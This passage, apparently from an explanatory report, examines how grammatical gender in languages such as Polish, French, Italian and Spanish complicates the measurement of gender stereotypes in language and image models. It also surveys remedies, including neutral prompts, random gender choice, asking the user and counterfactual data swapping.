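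Biesialska and colleagues subtracted the average for men from the average for women and averaged the result over agriculture, industry and services. Polish marks gender the most of the four languages, and its models showed the least bias. The researchers think Polish grammar may be the reason, since verbs and pronouns must agree with the person's gender.

Differences in measured stereotypes between languages may arise because some test sentences reveal the person's sex through grammar. Three of the five Polish sentences contain another word that shows it, such as the verb in *ubiegała się* ("she applied"). One of the German sentences does too, but none of the English or Spanish sentences do. Suppose a Polish model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 before this verb with the sector hidden and 0.29 with "construction" named. The association, measured as the natural log of the ratio, is only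 −0.03 because the verb already shows that the person is a woman. If an English model's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the association is −0.69. The Polish model could have the same stereotype about builders despite its weaker association.

Averaging over the sectors hides stereotypes too. A model that leans towards men by 0.4 in industry and towards women by 0.4 in services scores zero if it has no lean in agriculture.

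Biesialska and colleagues also compared the models' bias with scores on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality, where 1 means full equality. Germany scored 0.80, Spain 0.79, England 0.78 and Poland 0.71. Poland had the lowest equality score and the least biased models, but four countries are too few to separate the effects of grammar from those of culture.

### Removing names and pronouns

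A recent audit shows how easily grammatical agreement can be mistaken for a difference in content. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-4o and Grok-4, write about people in 18 occupations in English and Chinese. Nine of the twelve also wrote in French. The team trained a classifier to predict from a text's embedding whether its main character was female or male, then repeated the test after deleting names and a list of directly gendered words.

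The measure is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen text about a woman as more female than one about a man. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

| | Full text | Names and gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
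| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |

The deletions hid most of the information about gender in English and Chinese but almost none in French. Feng and colleagues attribute the French result to grammatical agreement rather than to the models portraying women and men more differently in French. Deleting *elle* (she) from *elle est devenue célèbre* ("she became famous") still leaves the feminine participle *devenue*. To find out whether the French stories also differ in content, the researchers would have to neutralise the agreement as well.

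The remaining signal in English and Chinese can't come from agreement. In one pair of English stories about children who want to be lawyers, the girl holds a trial in her treehouse and the boy holds one at school. Part of the signal may come from such differences in setting, and part may come from the characters' jobs. Each sample had equal numbers of female and male characters overall but not within each occupation, so the classifier could have learned that nurses in these texts are usually women.

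*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) comes closer to the missing French test. It removed names and gendered wording from German résumés that models had written, and a classifier could still often tell which were for women. For one model, Qwen 8B, the same measure was 0.754, similar to the score for the English news texts. The clues were mostly ordinary word choices, such as *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented).

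French doesn't score highest on the audit's direct measure of stereotypes either, and which language does depends on the writing task. Feng and colleagues subtracted the share of characters who went against a job's gender stereotype from the share who matched it. When models had to choose a gender for each job from a list, English scored between 0.5 and 0.8. In English stories the scores fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and in news they were near zero, because the models wrote mostly about women whatever the job. Chinese scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 across the three tasks. French differed mainly in its overall gender balance, with far more men than women in its stories.

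### Shared or local stereotypes

*EuroGEST* found much the same stereotypes in every language, but its design makes that result more likely. All its sentences come from one English list, so a stereotype that exists only in Russia cannot appear. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the list may reflect English-speaking norms. Each multilingual model also learns all its languages together, so it could apply to Finnish what it learned from English. Similarly, the link between gender and the adjectives models choose partly carries over from one language to another.

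Embeddings trained on a single language can't pick up associations from text in other languages, but they still link men with careers and women with family in French, German, Italian, Spanish and English. *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020) found this link in most of the languages it studied, though its strength varied.

Lewis and Lupyan compared the gender associations in each language's texts with speakers' results on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words when "man" shares a key with "career" or with "family". Speakers of languages with stronger gender associations tended to have stronger implicit associations themselves. In an account by Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan says the results are correlational but suggest a causal influence, while Lewis notes criticism of the test's reliability.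 According to The Swaddle's *Languages with greater gender biases have speakers with greater gender biases*, speakers also had stronger stereotypes where more job titles distinguish women from men. This is consistent with grammar influencing the connotations of nouns for people, but a culture that separates men's and women's work might also keep separate job titles for them.

*EuroGEST* also found some stereotypes that seem to be local. Three models of similar size associated childishness with women in Czech, weakness with women in Slovenian, and professionalism unusually strongly with men in Croatian. These related languages have very similar gender systems, so grammar probably doesn't explain the differences. They might be due to chance, because filtering left each language with a different set of sentences. Only 91 of the 194 sentences about childishness remained in Czech, and only 77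 of the 197 about weakness in Slovenian. Comparing the languages on the sentences they share would show whether the differences are real.

Stereotypes collected locally can be quite different from translated ones. Gamboa and colleagues describe workshops in rural India where women supplied sentences for a Hindi test, linking men with curiosity and women with reserve. A French team that adapted an American test had to drop some stereotypes, such as a link between gay men and cooking, because they didn't exist in France. Nobody appears to have built a test from local stereotypes for all five main languages in this report, so the agreement between languages may be partly due to using translations of the same English questions.

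## When a gendered association counts as harmful bias, and what can be done

When people call a model biased, they may mean that its output shows a statistical association, doesn't follow the user's instructions, slights a group of people, or leads to an unfair decision about someone. A model that calls feminine nouns "elegant" more often than masculine ones is biased in the first sense, but may not be in the other three.

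Rescigno and colleagues distinguish errors from bias when they score a program's translations from English into Italian. They call it an error if the program translates a person as a man when the English shows she is a woman, and bias if it uses a masculine or feminine form when the English leaves the person's sex open. In the second case, either form is acceptable Italian in a single sentence, so only an imbalance over many sentences counts against the program.

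Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define three kinds of harmful portrayal. Stereotyping, which can be flattering, treats members of a group as alike and different from others, and makes the shared trait a mark of membership. Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making any trait a mark of membership. Erasure ignores differences that matter, for example by denying that a group exists. They argue that such output does harm by strengthening a hierarchy in which some groups have more power and status than others. They hold that this happens as soon as the model produces the output, which makes it hard to test.

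Effects on readers are easier to test. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, showed people invented photo-search results with mistakes in them, such as a photo of a woman, with no oven in it, in a search for ovens. Participants found mistakes more harmful if the mistakes fitted a stereotype, and women felt this more strongly than men. The mistakes had little immediate effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, but one look at a results page is a weak test because people form such beliefs over years.

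An unfair decision deprives somebody of a job, a loan or some other benefit. Gamboa and colleagues report that the 106 papers in their review of models in languages other than English examine only how models portray people. Evidence about decisions made with French or Italian models is therefore scarce.

### Four cases

| | Association | Departs from the request | Demeaning or erasing | Unfair decision |
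|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge called elegant | Possibly | No | No | No |
| *Une sentinelle* (a guard) drawn as a woman | Yes, partly from grammar | Only if the user asked for a man | No | No |
| "Gossip" drawn as a woman | Yes, from a stereotype | No | Yes, if it happens routinely | No |
| An unnamed doctor written as a man | Yes | Only if the text shows she is a woman | Yes, if it happens routinely | Not directly, but women may pay to correct it |

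Calling a bridge elegant is the easiest case because it doesn't describe a person, though objects can still carry stereotypes about people. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans to each judge some of 80 kinds of object. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype for 13 objects, including handbags (women) and trucks (men). Nobody saw one for 18 others, including carrots and traffic lights. People usually explained a stereotype by who uses the object or what work they do with it, such as women cooking at an oven. Calling a bridge elegant has no such connection to what women do.

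A picture of a woman can correctly illustrate *une sentinelle*, since the noun can refer to a male or female guard, and the picture goes against the stereotype that guards are men. The grammar may have influenced the model, but that influence alone doesn't harm anybody.

A single picture of a woman gossiping doesn't imply anything about women in general, but a model that nearly always draws a woman for "a gossip" links women with something people look down on. The definitions by Corvi and colleagues apply to single outputs and would need some adapting to cover rates like this. In French, Italian and German, where the nouns for gossip are masculine, grammar may weaken the stereotype.

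It is harder to decide when defaulting to a male doctor is harmful. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) requires anyone who alleges erasure to specify six things: who or what the output erases, where this happens, which social or historical pattern makes it objectionable, what information the output should reflect, what a better output would be, and how the actual output plays down the target. Most of these are easy to specify for women doctors, but the information the output should reflect depends on the task. A masculine translation of "the doctor called" omits nothing from the English, which doesn't give the doctor's gender. But a model that writes a hundred stories about doctors should reflect the fact that many doctors are women, and it would erase them if all hundred doctors were men.

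Rescigno and colleagues examined translations from English to Italian by two models. When the English left a person's sex open and the Italian specified a gender, one model chose masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times, and the other chose masculine 221 times and feminine 29 times. The masculine counts include forms that an Italian speaker might intend as generic. Someone who thinks the masculine generic is neutral would find much less bias in these figures, although reading experiments in French and German suggest that readers don't take it as neutral.

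### What a masculine default costs

A woman who uses machine translation for her own biography has to correct every masculine form that wrongly refers to her. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this extra work in *What the Harm?*. They asked 88 professional translators and high-school students to correct Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish and German. Each participant edited half of their sentences to refer to women and the other half to refer to men. On average, 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes to correct for women and 1 hour 8 minutes for men, and the feminine versions needed about three times as much editing.

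Some of this work came from plain errors. The feminine versions took 36% longer even when the English gave the person's sex, with a word such as "she", and the gap was much wider when it didn't. All the test sentences referred to people in ways that require a gender in translation, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary text.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated that a translator paid by the amount of editing would charge about €203 for the feminine version of 5,629 words and €177 for the masculine one. This difference arises because the rate rises when edits reach about 10 per 100 words, and the feminine average was 10.9. At 9.9, the two versions would have cost the same. The difference in time is better evidence, but the usual automatic scores for gender bias in translation hardly predict it. Their correlation with the extra editing was only −0.19, where a perfect match would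 be −1.

### Whether grammar is itself a source of bias

Saeed and colleagues argue that the structure of a language can bias a model independently of content. Their nouns have the same meaning in French and English, but the French ones produce pictures with different proportions of men and women. Because who appears in pictures matters for fairness, they conclude that developers who test only in English will miss a source of bias. They also appeal to the neo-Whorfian hypothesis, but their argument doesn't need it, since a French article could change a picture even if no French speaker thought of guards as feminine.

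Rescigno and colleagues exclude nouns for things from any measure of social bias. In their view, the gender of such a noun is only grammatical, so it can't match or contradict anything social.

Saeed and colleagues reject the premise that a gender assigned by formal rules has only formal effects, because it may influence who appears in an image model's output. On the other side, Rescigno and colleagues dispute that the grammatical gender of a noun like *autorité* (authority) can conflict with a social gender.

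They have less to disagree about over *sentinelle*, because a guard is a person. Rescigno and colleagues say that nouns for living beings follow the being's natural gender, but the Italian *sentinella* is feminine even when the guard is a man. Under their rules, *la sentinella è stanca* ("the guard is tired") seems to count as a choice to make the guard a woman, although the adjective is feminine only because it agrees with the noun.

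Whether a gendered association with *autorité* counts as harmful bias depends on the task. In a translation, authority remains a thing rather than a person, and the noun's feminine article has no bearing on women. A prompt for a portrait of one person who embodies authority forces the model to choose a sex, and that choice can be skewed. Because the prompt introduced the person, the picture is evidence about how the model handles such prompts, and doesn't show that the noun's feminine gender is a prejudice.

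Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, hold that stereotypes are "a function of society, not of grammar". The stereotypes that models show in Finnish, which has no grammatical gender, support this. Grammar could still affect how strongly a stereotype appears in a particular output.

Saeed and colleagues accept that grammatical gender can reduce bias as well as increase it. For example, if the feminine *autorité* led a model to draw women in charge, it would counter the stereotype that authority belongs to men. Their results give little reason to expect this, since feminine nouns hardly raised the share of women. Masculine nouns with female stereotypes had a much larger effect, but they shifted the pictures from mostly women to mostly men, which only brought them from 27 percentage points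 away from equality to 24.

Portraying authority as a woman also doesn't give women authority. European painters portrayed Justice as a woman during centuries when women could not be judges. Some people also object when a stereotype is broken. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, when a photo search wrongly found cosmetics in a picture, men tended to find the error more harmful if the person pictured was a man. The researchers conclude that the harm people report can't be the only guide to which errors to fix.

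### Testing each language separately

Less bias in English doesn't guarantee less bias in other languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites research in which further training on English datasets made the multilingual model mBERT more biased in French and German. A developer who tested only the English output would not have noticed this increase.

Good tests need people who know the language. The translators who checked sentences for Rowe and colleagues had to decide whether the grammar required a male or female speaker and ignore whether the content sounded like something a man or a woman would say. Other researchers rewrote test sentences to avoid gender agreement. Gamboa and colleagues describe a French team that translated "Women talk a lot" as *Les femmes parlent à tort et à travers* ("Women talk without thinking") so that the version about men would differ in only one word.

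Testing can also be expensive. Saeed and colleagues spent $1,980, mostly on generating images, while Friedrich and colleagues put the cost of running their larger test on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 at over $30,000. Testing only detects bias, and 74 of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed didn't try any remedy.

### Neutral wording and random choice

Neutral prompts only partly reduced bias in the image models that Friedrich and colleagues tested. Specifying the sex works better, but only for users who know which one they want.

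*The power of Prompts* (2024) uses a longer instruction for translation into Spanish and Catalan. The model must look for clues to a person's gender in names, pronouns and context, and choose a gender at random if there are none.

Random choice makes the totals equal but doesn't make the translations more accurate. Suppose half the doctors in a set of English texts are women and the texts don't show which. A program that uses the masculine 86% of the time misdescribes 86% of the women and 14% of the men, or 50% of all the doctors. A program that chooses at random also misdescribes 50% of the doctors, but divides the mistakes more fairly, misdescribing half of each sex.

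A model also has to keep its choice of gender consistent. Rescigno and colleagues quote a model's translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" that uses a feminine adjective for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice", although both describe the same person.

### Asking the user

Asking the user which gender is meant reduces mistakes, because the user often knows the answer. The obvious way to ask is to offer every possible translation, but the number of translations grows quickly. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a sentence with N people of unspecified gender has 2^N translations, so a sentence with three such people has eight.

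*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) produces one translation that gives both the masculine and feminine forms wherever they differ, and links each form to the person it describes. In an example with a lawyer, a child and a judge, the English shows that the lawyer is a man, so only the child and the judge get two forms, and the user makes two choices instead of comparing four translations. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (2022) similarly rewrites Arabic sentences to suit the gender of the speaker and the person addressed.

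The model still has to apply the chosen gender correctly. In the experiments reported in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, language models given each person's gender in the prompt followed it less accurately for women than for men. Asking the user also interrupts them, and they may not know the doctor's sex. A program that translates thousands of web pages overnight has nobody to ask. Asking also doesn't help with a story about an invented doctor if the user has no preference.

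### Swapping genders in the training text

Changing the training text affects what the model does when nobody specifies a gender. For English, researchers have tried adding copies of sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged, so that the text contains as many female engineers as male ones. In Spanish, the article and adjective must change too, because changing only the noun in *el ingeniero experto* (the skilled engineer) gives the ungrammatical *el ingeniera experto*.

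Zmigrod and colleagues repaired the agreement in four steps. Their program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of a noun for a person, works out which other words must change, and produces their new forms. The third step uses a probability model called a Markov random field:

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the set of gender and number labels for all the words, T is the tree of grammatical links between them, and p gives their parts of speech. The product runs over every link, and ℓ is the type of link between words i and j. ψ is high when the labels of two linked words agree as the grammar requires, and φ is higher when a word keeps its original label. Once the program has made *ingeniero* feminine, the most probable labels for the other words make *el* and *experto* feminine too and leave *es* (is) unchanged.

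In a test on 136 Spanish sentences, about 90% of the words had the right form after the program ran, but it found only about 74% of the words that needed to change. It had trouble with "an engineer and a writer", where it failed to identify that both nouns described one person. It also failed to distinguish *alemán* meaning a German man from *alemán* meaning the German language.

The researchers then trained small language models on a million Wikipedia sentences each in Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew, with and without the swapped copies. They compared the probabilities of phrases such as *el ingeniero bueno* and *la ingeniera buena* (the good engineer). If the published figures are natural logarithms, the masculine phrase was about 40 times as probable as the feminine one with the original Spanish text, and about 7 times as probable with the swapped copies. Their measure of stereotyping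 fell by an average factor of 2.5 across the languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Swapping without repairing the agreement made the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* more probable than the correct *el ingeniero bueno*.

*El ingeniero* can mean a male engineer or an engineer of any gender, so giving it the same probability as *la ingeniera* may not be the right target. Swapping the gender in a general statement about engineers turns it into a statement about women only.

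Later projects ran into similar problems. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) used the method to make training sentences for translation into Spanish, French and Italian. It also tried making the swapped sentences with translation programs, but these had the bias the project was meant to remove, and the results were poor. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese, used a simple word list, which changed 17.4% of the sentences and left some grammatical errors.

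Swapping works for *profesor* (teacher) because *profesora* means the same thing except for the person's sex. The new sentence is correct Spanish and describes an equally possible situation, so the model learns that what writers say about male teachers can also be true of female ones. The method is less safe for pairs whose meanings have diverged, such as the French *gouvernante* (nanny) and *gouverneur* (governor), because the swap also changes the person's job.

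The Spanish noun *mesa* (table) has no masculine counterpart. *El mesa* is ungrammatical, and changing the ending of such a noun can produce a different word, as with *puerta* (door) and *puerto* (port). A sentence about a table also contains no claim about women that a masculine version could balance. Training on *el mesa* would teach the model incorrect Spanish without changing its stereotypes about people.

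*Sentinelle* can't be swapped either, although it refers to a person, because *un sentinelle* is wrong in modern French. A developer would have to keep the noun and change something else in the sentence, such as the guard's name from Paul to Marie, so that the model is trained on examples of both men and women described as *une sentinelle*.
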